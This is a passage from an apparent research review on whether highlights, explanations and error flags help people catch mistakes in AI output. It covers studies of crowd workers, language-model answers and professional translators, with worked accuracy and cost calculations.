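Other research on explanations also gives little reason to expect people to catch more errors. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports studies on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. People did better with the AI's advice, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

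The quality of an explanation can matter more when the judgement is subtle. *BiasX* (2023) gave crowd workers written explanations of the stereotypes implied by social media posts. On the hardest toxic posts, only 60% of the explanations written by a language model were accurate. Workers given the model's explanations judged 56.4% of these posts correctly, about eight percentage points below workers given explanations by experts. Workers with expert explanations also did better than workers with none. The expert explanations gave workers an interpretation they might not have thought of, which highlighting a few words would not do.

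### Workers who are not operators

Most of the research in section 2 concerned people who learn a system, work with it for a long time and answer for what goes wrong. Crowd workers rarely do any of these things.

Paid crowd workers get little training and work in short sessions. In a 2025 experiment on checking AI suggestions, described below, participants saw three screens of instructions and two examples. A typical worker on the social technology question made about nine judgements at half a minute each, or about five minutes of work. In the privacy policy research, 88.5% of workers in the main study read only one policy. In the 1993 flight simulations, by contrast, complacency took about 20 minutes to appear. Crowd experiments this short can therefore show whether people trust a highlight at first sight, but they provide little evidence about whether a long run of good highlights makes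 people careless.

Crowd workers move between employers and tasks from day to day, so they bring habits from one aid to another. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) released the data from the three document experiments in *Crowdsourced dataset to study the generation and impact of text highlighting* and counted 1,851 workers overall. The separate counts for the three experiments add up to 2,627, so hundreds of people probably took part more than once, perhaps with good highlights one time and bad ones another.

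Crowd workers get less feedback than pilots do. The document experiments began with a test page and hid one question with a known answer on each later page so that the employer could monitor accuracy, but nobody told workers whether their answers on the other documents were right. Workers could still tell that a highlight was useless when the marked sentence had nothing to do with the question, but they had no similar way to learn that they had missed something in the unmarked text. They improved with practice only when they had highlights, making fewer mistakes on later pages, though some of this improvement may have come from weaker workers leaving early.

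Errors have consequences for crowd workers only if an employer notices them. The privacy policy study admitted people with an approval rate of at least 95% on 500 earlier tasks, and Carton and colleagues required the same rate on 1,000. When an employer rejects someone's work, that rate falls and the person can lose future jobs. Workers therefore have a strong reason to avoid answers that look careless, but much less reason to find errors that the employer would also miss.

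### What pay per item does to the saving

Workers in the document experiments earned five cents per abstract and two cents per book review, so their hourly pay depended on their speed, whereas operators usually earn the same whether or not they check a reading. At the median times, excluding time spent on instructions, a worker earned about $4.60 an hour on book reviews without highlights and $7.60 with useful highlights.

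The employer's cost per judgement stayed the same because workers were paid a fixed price per item. Section 1 calculated that cost as time multiplied by hourly pay, but under a fixed price, workers keep the time saved until the employer lowers the price. If the employer lowers it, workers need the highlights to earn what they earned before, and have even less reason to read the unhighlighted text.

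Paying for correct answers should help, but the sums are small. Carton and colleagues paid $1.25 plus five cents for each correct estimate. The three-point drop in accuracy among workers with highlights, even if real, cost each of them about seven cents over the whole task. If spending five extra seconds on a comment raised the chance of a correct answer by ten percentage points, the worker would earn half a cent more on average, or $3.60 an hour for the added time. Someone who could earn more on another task would have no financial reason to spend the extra time.

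Higher pay may attract or encourage more careful work. Wilson and colleagues paid $6 a policy, about $15 an hour in their main study, and very few workers submitted bogus answers. The researchers thought the pay and the required approval rate might be among the reasons, but they did not test different pay rates.

### Highlights change who does the work

Crowd workers can also leave after seeing a task. In the six-abstract-per-page version of the second document experiment, only 23% of workers assigned to the task without highlights went on to do it, compared with 41% of those assigned to it with highlights. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* suggests that highlights made the work look easier, and that the few who stayed without them were more committed.

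An employer would welcome the higher uptake because the work gets done sooner and less money goes to people who complete the paid test page and then quit. But the higher uptake makes the accuracy of the two groups hard to compare. Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, but different kinds of people then left each one.

In a hypothetical experiment, 100 workers are assigned to each version. In each group, the 23 most committed workers do the task and judge 70% of abstracts correctly. The highlights lead another 18 to do the task, and they judge 60% correctly. Average accuracy would be 70% without highlights and about 66% with them, even though the highlights had not changed any judgements. Similarly, the equal medians in the real experiment could hide an improvement in each person's performance.

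Differences in who took part could also distort the estimate of time saved. If the less committed workers were naturally faster, some of the 44% reduction came from their speed rather than from the highlights. The 34% reduction in the task with more pages is probably a safer estimate, since the researchers reported a gap in uptake only for the longer pages. Salaried reviewers usually cannot decline a batch, so a company that tests highlights on crowd workers should not expect the same effect on who takes part among its staff.

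### Effort and attitudes to AI

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger and more recent experiment on how much work people will do to correct an AI. The researchers recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was right. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves. The suggestions were verdicts rather than highlights, but the task closely resembled reviewing AI output.

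Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones than participants who only had to mark the error. This fits the effort account in section 4, because rejecting a suggested figure took them more work than accepting it. A form that asks reviewers to explain every error could also discourage them from reporting errors.

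Yet overall accuracy was slightly higher when people had to supply a correction (68% against 66%), because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Having to find a replacement may have stopped some people from rejecting a figure on a vague suspicion. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, Beck and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong. If errors were as rare as in the running task, the same behaviour would improve accuracy by more, but people who had to supply corrections would still miss more errors.

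Beck and colleagues found no clear effect from offering a bonus. They offered 75 pence to the most accurate 10% of participants, on top of a payment of £1.95. The bonus was worth about 7.5 pence to an average participant, and winning it depended on how accurate the others were. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer did reduce over-reliance. Beck and colleagues also suggest that their participants may already have been trying their best and found some of the tables too hard.

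The detection rates for different types of error support that explanation. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the definitions in the instructions. A highlight on the correct cell of the table might make the first two types quicker to find, but it would give little help to someone who did not understand which emissions should count.

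In the mammogram study in section 4, every reader began with a run of correct suggestions. In this experiment, the first three suggestions were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the rest. This made no meaningful difference to how people judged the next seven. But three items may be too few to build or destroy trust, and participants received no feedback, so many of those who started with three wrong suggestions may not have realised they were wrong.

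Attitudes to AI mattered more than any of these arrangements. A week before the task, 1,230 participants completed a survey on AI and automation. Those with more negative views accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Beck and colleagues consider the participants who had not taken the survey most representative of the workers an employer would normally get. That group performed about as well as the participants with more favourable views.

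The experiment did not assign people their attitudes, so something else about sceptical people may have made them more accurate. It also had no group without AI suggestions, so it cannot show whether the suggestions helped or harmed anyone. It does suggest that two crowds could respond quite differently to the same highlights, and that changing who does a task could matter as much as changing the task.

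### Workers who use AI themselves

Highlights can affect a judgement only if a person reads them, and crowd workers can now hand a task to a language model. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had paid crowd workers for written answers, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a language model. The paper cites an earlier estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions.

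These figures concern written answers. The rate of AI use may be higher or lower in tasks that require only a label or a click, but AI use would be harder to detect there. Researchers who noticed it most often relied on a typical AI writing style, which a click on "incorrect" does not reveal, or on unusually fast answers.

Speed is a poor way to detect dishonest work when only some workers have highlights. An employer who discards everyone who finishes in under 15 seconds will remove more honest workers from the group with highlights than from the group without them, so the comparison between the groups will depend partly on that cutoff.

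The experiments on documents, privacy policies and toxic comments all took place before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so their workers almost certainly did their own reading. A replication today could not assume this. Most of the 44 researchers who had seen workers use AI had expected it and taken precautions, such as warnings, attention checks or blocking copy and paste, but these had not prevented it. If workers used AI to review a model's answers, an employer could be paying for a second model's opinion instead of human judgement, and the workers would not have read the highlights.

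## Do highlights help people catch wrong answers from language models?

Most of the crowd workers in the last section sorted documents. But several recent experiments have tested highlights and other aids on people who judge a language model's answers.

### Highlights on a model's reasoning

*HoT*, short for "highlighted chain of thought", tests a way of prompting a language model. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its final answer. The researchers prompt the model to repeat the question with tags around the key facts, then write its reasoning with matching tags wherever it uses one of those facts. Software turns the tags into colours, so a reader can see that the "85 miles" in a calculation comes from the question.

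To test whether the colours help people, the researchers took 60 right and 60 wrong answers, half to arithmetic problems and half to questions about a short passage. Each of 63 university students judged ten answers. Some students saw the colours, and the others saw the same answers without them. The students had up to two minutes per answer and could not use outside resources or scratch paper.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
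|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.26 s | 62.38 s |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84.48% | 78.82% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.83% | 72.21% |

Students with highlights were faster and somewhat better at recognising right answers, but they caught little more than half of the wrong ones.

### The share of wrong answers decides the total

Because half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, overall accuracy was lower with highlights, at about 70% against 76%. The balance changes when errors are rarer. If p is the share of answers that are wrong, highlights add 5.66 points on the right answers and cost 17.38 points on the wrong ones, so they raise overall accuracy only if

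5.66 × (1 − p) > 17.38 × p.

The break-even point is therefore 5.66/23.04, or about 25%. Only 10% of the answers in the running task are wrong, so the students' rates would produce a gain.

| 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 55 | 72 |
| Right answers rejected | 140 | 191 |
| All answers judged correctly | 815 | 782 |
| Reviewing time | 13.1 hours | 17.3 hours |

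At $90 an hour, the time saved is worth about $380, or $22 for each of the 17 additional errors that reviewers miss. Reviewers also no longer reject 51 right answers, and a team that values this could accept a somewhat higher cost per missed error, but many errors in medicine or law would cost far more than that.

The researchers made a similar calculation for 17 sets of test questions and estimated that people's accuracy would rise by an average of 3.33 points. The main exception was a spatial reasoning test on which the models were right only 47% to 72% of the time. The researchers estimated that accuracy on that test would fall by about two points, which is consistent with the 25% break-even point.

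The prompt also makes the models more accurate. On four sets of arithmetic problems, five models gave wrong answers to an average of about 12.5% of questions with ordinary step-by-step prompting and 9.8% with the tags. If the students' detection rates applied to 1,000 such answers, readers would miss about 35 errors with ordinary prompting, 44 with the new prompt and its highlights, and 27 with the new prompt and the highlights hidden. A developer can hide the highlights by deleting the tags before showing the answer, as the researchers did for the students without highlights.

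### Mostly a change in willingness to accept

Without highlights, the students' d′ was 0.59 − (−0.80), or about 1.4. With highlights it was 0.12 − (−1.01), or about 1.1. A common measure of the decision criterion is

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(mistaken-rejection rate)].

A criterion (c) of zero means no bias, and a positive value means a bias towards accepting. Highlights raised c from about 0.1 to about 0.45. If discrimination (d′) had stayed at 1.4, this shift would have lowered the detection rate from 72% to about 60%. The change in criterion therefore accounts for roughly 12 of the 17 percentage points lost, and poorer discrimination accounts for the other five.

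Students' accuracy on wrong answers varied more with highlights (a standard deviation of 30 points) than without them (22 points). Each student saw only about five wrong answers, so luck alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 20 points. Luck could explain nearly all of the variation without highlights but not all of it with them, so some students were probably much easier to mislead than others.

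The small sample matters most for the break-even point. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the loss on wrong answers is about 4 to 31 points, so some loss is likely. The gain on right answers could easily be chance. If highlights do not help people recognise right answers, they would not improve overall accuracy, however rare wrong answers are.

The scoring rule is another reason to doubt that gain. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded a judgement of "incorrect", which counts as a success on a wrong answer and a failure on a right one. Students without highlights were slower and probably ran out of time more often. If 7% of their answers timed out and none of the other group's did, leaving out the time-outs would erase the highlights' advantage on right answers but narrow the gap on wrong ones only from 17 points to about 15.

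### What the students overlooked

One of the wrong answers that students accepted was a count of the field goals a player kicked in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The model highlighted two field goals, left the third unmarked and answered two. As predicted in Section 4, students missed an error that lay in text with no highlight.

In other accepted answers, the highlights were suitable but the mistake was elsewhere. In one, the model multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. In another, it used the right facts about a music festival's budget but did not subtract a youth club's contribution. In a third, it counted every region that an uprising had reached, although the question was only about where the uprising had started. More complete highlighting would not have exposed these errors, because the facts were correct and the model had misused them.

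Highlights of this kind can also do little except support the answer. Each colour is another sign to the reader that the model worked properly, and none marks a fact that counts against the conclusion. Based on Section 4, evidence cues like these should mislead people less than verdicts do. *HoT* did not test verdicts, but its results suggest that evidence cues can also be misleading when the model that wrote the answer selects the evidence.

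### Retrieved passages and written explanations

Evidence from outside the answer may work differently. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, the experiment introduced in section 4. They recruited 162 people through Prolific to check details that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. Each person judged 15 answers with one kind of help: the whole article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, or a language model's explanation.

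On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The model that wrote them, GPT-OSS-20B, had made no mistakes on these articles unprompted, so the researchers prompted it to write plausible wrong answers. One of these placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada.

| | Whole article | Retrieved paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
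| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The last row can be calculated from the two above it, because when 30% of the answers are wrong, the detection rate equals (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3)/0.6. People with explanations caught about half as many errors as people in either of the other groups, although the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant.

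The same figures give a d′ of between 1.8 and 2.0 for every group. People could tell right answers from wrong ones about equally well with any of the three kinds of help, but they accepted answers much more readily after reading an explanation. In the running task, where errors are rarer, this readiness would look like an advantage. Readers of explanations would catch the fewest errors but judge about 92% of the answers correctly, compared with 89% for readers of the whole article and 84% for readers of retrieved paragraphs.

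Asking the reviewers would not reveal the problem either, because all three groups were about equally confident in their judgements. People given explanations trusted them no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs, but they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more than the other groups did.

The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage in one way. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had prompted that AI to justify the answer. Even so, it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. An AI prompted to look for mistakes might mislead people less. However, the researchers excluded participants who repeatedly failed to open the help, so the missed errors mostly came from people who had looked at an explanation and believed it.

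Retrieved paragraphs can give readers a reason to doubt an answer, which the colours in *HoT* cannot. For example, a search for "Alberta, Canada" in an article about Scotland finds no paragraph that confirms the location, and a reader can take this as a warning. But people also rejected more right answers with retrieved paragraphs (about 16%) than with the whole article (9%), as section 4 suggested they might when evidence is incomplete.

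For simple answers such as a location, the kind of help made no clear difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people did best with the whole article, although its advantage was statistically significant only over explanations. Three paragraphs may be enough to check where a study took place but not to check a list of every threat a species faces.

### Evidence for the most doubtful sentences

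Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help on harder material. Their assistant rated 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. It rated each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers used the agreement among those ratings to measure its confidence. Their main comparison covers the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence. The assistant's ratings were right on only 60.5% of these, so people could not do well by copying them.

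| Help shown | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and judgements | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

One caption in the paper gives the unaided score as 69.3%, but the other results are consistent with 67.3%. The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.

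Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy. Reasoning and judgements together helped people most when the assistant was right and harmed them most when it was wrong, so the overall gain was small. Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference, and the same was true of a pair of arguments, one for "Accurate" and one for "Inaccurate". The researchers suspect that people ignored much of the paired arguments because they were twice as long as any other form of help.

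The evidence against showing reasoning and judgements is stronger than the evidence for showing quotations. The harm on sentences that the assistant got wrong was far too large to be likely by chance. The benefit of quotations had a p-value of 0.023, and nine independent comparisons would have nearly a one-in-five chance of producing at least one result that strong by luck. People who saw only quotations were also not significantly more accurate than people who saw the reasoning and judgements as well.

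Paying raters for accuracy did not make them less likely to follow bad advice. In a further test, raters earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. On the sentences that the assistant got wrong, unaided raters' accuracy rose from about 61% to 67%. Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and judgements still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus. A bonus had worked in the maze experiments, perhaps because anyone who traced the route would find the flaw, while someone who carefully checks a doubtful sentence may still find nothing decisive.

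### Did the evidence save any time?

In the study by Jain and colleagues, every form of help made people slower. Search results alone added the most time, and quotations also added a lot, perhaps because raters followed the links to read more. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, however, retrieved paragraphs cut the time for a correct judgement by 28%.

This is probably because the paragraphs replaced the article, which people in that group could not open. Raters checking Gemini's sentences could search the web whether or not they had help, so the quotations gave them more to read. Evidence saves time if reviewers read it instead of the source. But they then depend on the software to select the right passage, and if they open the source to check, they lose some of the time they saved.

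These results cast some doubt on whether a highlight can make review both faster and more accurate. The quotations seem to have improved accuracy but slowed review. The retrieved paragraphs saved time, with no clear loss of accuracy on simple answers but a possible loss on complex ones. The colours in *HoT* saved time but lowered the detection rate.

### The benefit disappeared with practice

Jain and colleagues later ran another round with the same pool of raters, many of whom had more experience by then. Unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on all sentences, and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the doubtful ones. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. The fullest help, which added reasoning, judgements and a confidence score, reduced accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

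This makes sense because the assistant had not improved. A person who is right 67% of the time may gain from an assistant that is right 60.5% of the time and finds useful quotations, but someone who is right 74% of the time has less to gain and just as much to lose by following its verdicts. Better raters may also have been more likely to return, which could explain some of the change. Either way, a company that tests its highlights on new reviewers could keep using them long after they stop helping.

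Practice also affects the paper's most impressive result. A combined system used the assistant's rating when its confidence was high and a majority vote of human raters otherwise. The system was right on 89.3% of sentences when the raters worked unaided and 91.3% when they had search results and quotations. But the unaided votes came from the first round, and the aided votes came from a later round that was open to experienced raters. When both groups worked in the same round, the system was right on 90.3% of sentences with unaided raters and 90.5% with aided ones.

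### Two candidate answers

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Participants answered questions themselves instead of judging finished answers. The questions ranged from graduate-level science to whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. On 122 questions where the model's confidence was low, some participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

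Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% without the suggestions to 38.3% with them, almost the same as the model's own 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on questions it got wrong. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

People did no worse on the questions where the model was wrong, so this is not over-reliance as section 1 defines it, though Xu and colleagues call it that. The suggestions helped people when the model was right, but did little to help them notice when it was wrong. They were most useful when they saved work, for example by giving a reader of a long text a specific claim to look for. On tedious tasks, some people used a wrong suggestion to avoid doing the work at all.

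A team that collects several judgements on each question would gain less from the suggestions. The majority vote of three people was right 35.2% of the time without suggestions and 38.5% with them, a gain of 3.3 points compared with ten for individuals. Majority votes work best when people make different mistakes, and people who read the same two suggestions are more likely to make the same mistakes.

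### Marking the places where a model is unsure

Flagging errors requires predicting where they are. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) it writes, so developers can easily mark the low-probability tokens. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested such marks with 30 programmers who used an AI tool to complete code. The marks were no better than no highlights.

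A second type of highlight marked the tokens that programmers were most likely to change or delete. These highlights let programmers finish tasks faster and make more targeted edits, and programmers preferred them to the alternatives.

A low probability is a poor sign of error because the probability may be split among several options that would all work, such as two sensible names for a variable. A model may also assign a high probability to a function that does the wrong thing. Predicted edits are closer to what a programmer needs to know, but if the predictions reflect what programmers usually change, they will miss the kinds of error that programmers usually overlook.

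On some tasks, a model's confidence may contain no useful information. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones on the three sets of questions about deceptive AI behaviour. Flags based on this confidence would have a d′ close to zero, far below 1.35, the threshold for a useful aid given in section 2.

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough method. Its system, ReasonDiag, divides a model's reasoning into sentences, searches the web for evidence on factual claims, and translates logical steps into formulas that a program can check. Readers can click on a flag to see the evidence or earlier steps behind it. On 13 long pieces of reasoning, the flags had an average recall of 80.1% and a precision of 30.6%. Simply prompting GPT-5 to judge each sentence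 gave a recall of 65.8% and a precision of 43.2%.

The low precision is partly deliberate. The system flags a claim if sources conflict or if it finds no sources, because Chen and colleagues consider a missed error worse than a needless check. That is reasonable if readers keep checking after many false flags. In the running task, where break-even recall was 0.85, even these flags would make the reviewer slightly worse at catching errors. But readers who can inspect the reasons for a flag may behave differently.

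Sixteen people tried the system and gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for helping them find errors. The interviews had no comparison group, so the ratings show that people liked the flags, but not that they caught more errors. In the experiment on retrieved passages, people with explanations were as confident as everyone else even though they missed more than half of the errors.

### When nearly every answer is right

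By late 2026, developers had replaced most of the models in these experiments with better ones. The students in *HoT* judged answers from models of the GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 generation. Jain and colleagues' assistant, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, checked sentences Gemini had written in late 2023 and early 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, which changes the reviewer's task.

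GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of 180 short factual questions correctly, while the majority vote of people who could use the internet was right on 81.7%. The model made three mistakes and the people made 33, so the model was right and the people were wrong on at least 30 questions, and the reverse was true on at most three. A reviewer who overruled the model at every disagreement would have made the results much worse.

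Suppose the share of wrong answers in the running task falls from 10% to 2%, and the program still flags 60% of the wrong answers and 6.7% of the right ones. The share of flagged answers that are wrong then falls from 50% to about 16%, and fewer than one in 100 unflagged answers is wrong. In section 4, a four-minute check of an unflagged answer was worthwhile if a missed error cost more than about $130. With fewer wrong answers, that threshold rises to about $690.

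Even a reviewer who never gets tired should reject fewer answers when errors are rare. Suppose someone has a d′ of 1.8 and only wants to be right as often as possible. In units of d′, measured from the average suspicion that right answers arouse, the best cut-off for rejecting an answer is

d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′,

where p is the share of answers that are wrong and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Share of answers wrong | Best cut-off | Errors caught |
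|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 | 82% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 37% |
| 2% | 3.1 | 10% |

The reviewer catches fewer errors because a somewhat suspicious answer is still probably right when errors are rare. The rare-target searches in section 3 showed the same tendency, although people may not adjust to the rarity of errors as much as this calculation suggests. A reviewer whose job is to find errors should adjust less, since a missed error usually does more harm than a needless rejection. An employer who measures reviewers by overall accuracy encourages them to adjust more.

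A better model may still reduce the number of errors that get through, even if people review its answers less effectively. If 2% of 1,000 answers were wrong, a reviewer who accepted everything would let 20 errors through. If 10% were wrong, the students without highlights would let 28 through.

However, the errors that remain may be harder to catch. In Jain and colleagues' study, unaided raters were less accurate on the sentences the assistant got wrong than on those it got right. Xu and colleagues found that people also struggled with many of the questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong. As models stop making mistakes that a layperson can spot, detection rates from experiments on older models will probably overstate how well people catch errors in newer ones.

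Long sessions could lower catch rates further. The students in *HoT* worked for at most 20 minutes, and half of the answers they saw were wrong. Participants in the experiment by Irons and colleagues took an average of 17 minutes, and about one in every three or four answers they saw was wrong. Neither group had a long run of right answers that might have made them careless. If only 2% of answers were wrong, a reviewer who spent four minutes on each would see a wrong one about once every three hours and 20 minutes. People in Mackworth's experiments began to miss more events within half an hour.

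## Do expert reviewers respond differently?

The people in the last section were students and online participants. As models improve, the errors that remain are increasingly ones such people cannot spot. Companies therefore hire specialists to review translations, code and medical text. The best evidence on how specialists use highlights comes from translation, because many translators already mark errors in text as part of their work.

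### Translators who start from marked errors

Research teams regularly pay translators to judge machine translation systems. In one common method, the translator marks each error in a short segment as minor or major, then scores the segment from 0 to 100. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) tested a version in which a GPT-4-based program marked errors first. Translators could keep, change, delete or add marks, and always chose the score themselves. The program leaned towards marking too much, because deleting a false mark takes less effort than searching a whole segment for a missed error. The researchers hired 21 professional translators to check translations from English into German.

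Time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, but time per segment fell only from 58 seconds to 52, or about 10%. The two differ because marks per segment rose from 0.45 to 1.63, and the program alone had supplied 1.51. Time per marked error counts the program's marks as the reviewer's work, and it would fall even further if the program marked every word. Time per segment is therefore the safer guide to what a team would save. The 71-second figure is also hard to reconcile with the other averages, since 58 seconds per segment at 0.45 marks per segment would be about 129 seconds per mark.

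To test the translators' attention, the researchers damaged some segments and made sure the program did not mark the damage. In one example, "again yesterday" became "squirrels are never". Each translator also saw the intact version.

| | With the program's marks | Without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the planted error | 71% | 56% |
| Gave the damaged version a lower score | 76% | 86% |
| Average score, intact version | 75.8 | 79.5 |
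| Average score, damaged version | 52.6 | 52.6 |

The first row is evidence against the prediction that reviewers mostly miss errors in unmarked text, because translators who were given marks caught more of the unmarked damage. But many translators without marks seem to have noticed the damage and lowered the score without marking anything, so 56% probably understates how much they noticed. The translators who were given marks may have marked more just because correcting a list of marks got them into the habit.

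The scores showed a different pattern. Both groups gave damaged segments the same average score, but the translators who saw the program's marks scored intact segments almost four points lower. These marks, some of them false, seem to have made good translations look worse, which narrowed the score gap between intact and damaged versions. A team that uses reviewers' scores to choose between systems would care more about this narrower gap than about the extra marks.

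Translators accepted less of the program's marking after it failed, going from 84% of its marks in the document just before a planted error to 73% in the document just after. They changed about as many marks at the end of the job as at the start, and Zouhar and colleagues conclude that the translators did not become more reliant over time. This is reassuring but not decisive, because a steady number of changes does not show how many errors the translators overlooked.

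The same problem affects Zouhar and colleagues' proposal to save work by skipping human review of segments in which the program finds no errors. The program found none in 24% of segments, and translators added none to 88% of those. The researchers take this as confirmation that the program misses little. But translators who trusted the program to find every error would also have added none. Telling the two explanations apart would require a group that checked the same segments without seeing the program's marks.

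### Why shared marks make reviewers agree

Agreement between reviewers is a common measure of quality, and it rose with the program's marks. The correlation between two translators' scores went from 0.376 to 0.533. When the researchers calculated scores from the marks instead, it went from 0.327 to 0.671. Much of the second increase is automatic, because two people who accept every mark will agree perfectly whether or not the marks are right.

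The first increase is harder to interpret, because the translators chose those scores themselves. Suppose each score is the sum of the segment's true quality, the reviewer's own random error and, when there are shared marks, an error that all reviewers pick up from the program. If true quality has a variance of 1, an agreement of 0.376 between unaided reviewers implies a random error with a variance of about 1.66, because

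agreement = shared variance / total variance = 1 / (1 + 1.66).

The marks could raise agreement to 0.533 in two ways. They could make reviewers less erratic, cutting the variance of their random error to 0.88, which would raise each reviewer's correlation with true quality from 0.61 to 0.73. Or they could leave reviewers as erratic as before but introduce an error from the program that all reviewers share, with a variance of 0.89. Each reviewer's correlation with true quality would then fall from 0.61 to 0.53.

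Hiring more reviewers would not solve the second problem. The average score of five unaided reviewers would correlate at 0.87 with true quality, because their random errors partly cancel out. With the shared error, the correlation would be only 0.67 for five reviewers and could not exceed 0.73 for any number.

The marking program probably steadied the real translators' judgement but also led them to share some of its errors. Their aided scores correlated slightly better than their unaided ones with error marks that other experts had made for a separate project (0.29 against 0.24). But the aided translators and the program both ranked a translation system built on GPT-4 first, which suggests shared error because the program was also built on GPT-4. Zouhar and colleagues warn that the method may favour systems that share a model with the aid. A company that uses the same model to write answers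 and to flag them runs the same risk, and high agreement among its reviewers would not reveal it.

### Four kinds of highlight

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) examined whether highlights help translators who must correct a translation instead of scoring it. The study involved 42 professionals, 24 of whom did the main task of correcting social media posts and medical abstracts machine-translated from English into Italian or Dutch.

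One group of editors saw no highlights. A second saw highlights on passages that at least two of three earlier editors had changed, which the researchers treated as the best available standard. A third saw highlights from a program trained on human error annotations, and a fourth saw highlights where the translation model had been uncertain. The researchers timed the editors on a practice task, then assigned one fast, one average and one slow editor in each language to each group.

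| | No highlights | Human marks | Trained program | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text edited, Italian | 5% | 12% | 16% | 13% |
| Text edited, Dutch | 14% | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| Major errors left, Italian | 19 | 6 | 28 | 42 |
| Major errors left, Dutch | 24 | 32 | 30 | 18 |
| Planted errors highlighted | – | 65% | 62% | 100% |
| Planted errors corrected | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |

No kind of highlight made editors consistently faster. Editing time depended far more on the editor and the segment. A statistical model explained 93% of the variation in editing time with those two factors included and 41% without them. The paper reports that highlights sped up work into Italian, but the model's coefficients for Italian with highlights are positive. Since the model predicts editing time, that would mean slower work.

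Subject matter may also affect speed. The researchers compared each editor's pace in the main task with their pace on later texts without highlights. About two-thirds of the editors who had used highlights were slower with them on medical abstracts, by up to a factor of two, and the same proportion were faster on social media posts, by up to a factor of three. The researchers suggest that editors stop to check terminology when a medical term is highlighted, while a clumsy phrase in a post is quick to fix. However, the medical text in the later task was only 257 words long, so one difficult sentence could have distorted the comparison.

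Among editors working into Italian, those with highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without. Among editors working into Dutch, those with highlights changed about a third less. The researchers think culture may play a part. But each group had only three editors, so the Italian editors without highlights may simply have been people who change little.

Quality varied just as much. In the sample that other translators later checked, the raw translations contained 55 major errors in Italian and 39 in Dutch. With human marks, Italian editors left the fewest major errors, but Dutch editors left the most. The uncertainty marks had the opposite result. These reversals look more like differences between small groups of people than effects of the highlights.

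Planted errors give a clearer result. The researchers added 13 serious errors to each language's texts, such as a missing "no" or two swapped numbers. Editors with any kind of highlight corrected 60% to 63% of them, compared with 44% for editors without highlights. This is one of the few results in which highlights helped people, in this case professional editors, catch more errors. But the improvement did not depend on how many of the planted errors the highlights covered. The uncertainty marks covered all of them, and editors still left 40% uncorrected. Six editors contributed to each figure, so one careful person could account for part of the gain.

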